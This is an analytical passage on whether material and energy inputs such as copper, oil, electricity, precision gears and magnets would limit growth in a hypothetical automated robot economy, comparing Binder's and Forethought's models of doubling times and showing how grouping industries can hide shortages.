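Binder expects the capital needed for copper and similar metals to rise two- to threefold over the first several doublings of the economy, and the capital needed for iron to rise about 1.5-fold. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year and lengthen the doubling time by about a week. The effect is small because mining is only about 1% of output. He thinks this is an overestimate, since manufacturers would use less of the metals that became expensive.

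Oil would be a larger problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. If the economy replaced fossil fuels with nuclear power, it would grow at 0.50 a year and double in about 17 months. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the rate would be 0.45. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so making the solar supply reliable would probably slow growth further.

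These results are good evidence that poorer ore would not stop a mature automated economy. But the model assumes that mines already grow at the same rate as everything else, so it cannot show whether a young sector could get enough copper while new mines were under construction.

Binder's model of the transition starts from today's industries instead. In that model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, while robot production climbs into the tens of millions. The second doubling of electricity takes only two more years. Generation grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital, whereas machinery makers can expand quickly from a small share of the economy.

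The number of robots can grow faster than the power supply because robots use little of it at first. At 1.4 kW each, including their data centres, 20 million robots need 28 gigawatts, about as much as 28 large nuclear reactors produce. The supply of an essential input can therefore grow slowly for years without holding back the sector, as long as the sector buys only a small share of it.

### Shortages that averages hide

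The industries in the transition model are too broad to show a shortage of reducers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that machinery makers sell $100 billion of goods a year, including $1 billion of precision gears, and that robot makers need $3 billion of those goods, including all the gears. A model that treats machinery as a single product would put robot makers' share at 3%, which leaves room for five more doublings, even though they already need the whole supply of gears.

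The error matters less if a factory that makes pumps can switch to making gears within a few months, because then the limit is the industry's total capacity. It matters most for products that need special equipment or skills, such as six-axis force sensors and, as Binder has acknowledged, possibly chips.

Grouping industries can make growth look too fast, but it can also lower the calculated rate. When Binder groups the 398 industries of his long-run calculation into 71, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.71, because the model can no longer shift toward the individual industries that grow fastest.

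Forethought's estimate of the doubling time uses an even broader average, since it compares the output of all American manufacturing with the value of its capital. Davidson says the estimate includes resource costs implicitly, because the same capital could produce raw materials or factories. That is reasonable over a decade, when companies can replace one kind of equipment with another, but not over a single year, because they cannot use a car press to mine copper or grind gears.

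### A stop, a pause or a price rise

Shortages of different inputs would affect growth differently. Reaching an input's absorption date would raise its price without stopping growth if suppliers had expanded in time or robot makers could easily switch to something else. This could be true of neodymium magnets. They cost about $160 per robot, so robot makers could pay far more for them while redesigning many robots to use heavier ferrite motors. Solar companies made a similar change when they cut the amount of silver in each panel.

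If suppliers could expand but started too late, growth in robot production would pause for roughly as long as it takes to build new capacity, minus however much warning the suppliers had. Gear factories in China take about a year to build, so even if suppliers had not prepared at all, the delay might be only a year, unless the grinding machines took longer to arrive. The number of robots in use would still rise by about two-thirds during that year. If robot assembly plants kept expanding during the pause, production could jump when the new gears arrived and make up some of the lost time.

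Growth would stop for good only if robots needed an input whose supply could not grow at any price and which the sector could not recover from old robots. None of the inputs covered here clearly meets all of those conditions. Copper could come closest in practice, even though aluminium can replace much of it and scrap can be recycled. If the sector had already outbid most other buyers and new mines still took 15 to 20 years to open, robot production could grow only a few percent a year until they opened. For a sector that had been doubling every year, that would look much like a stop.
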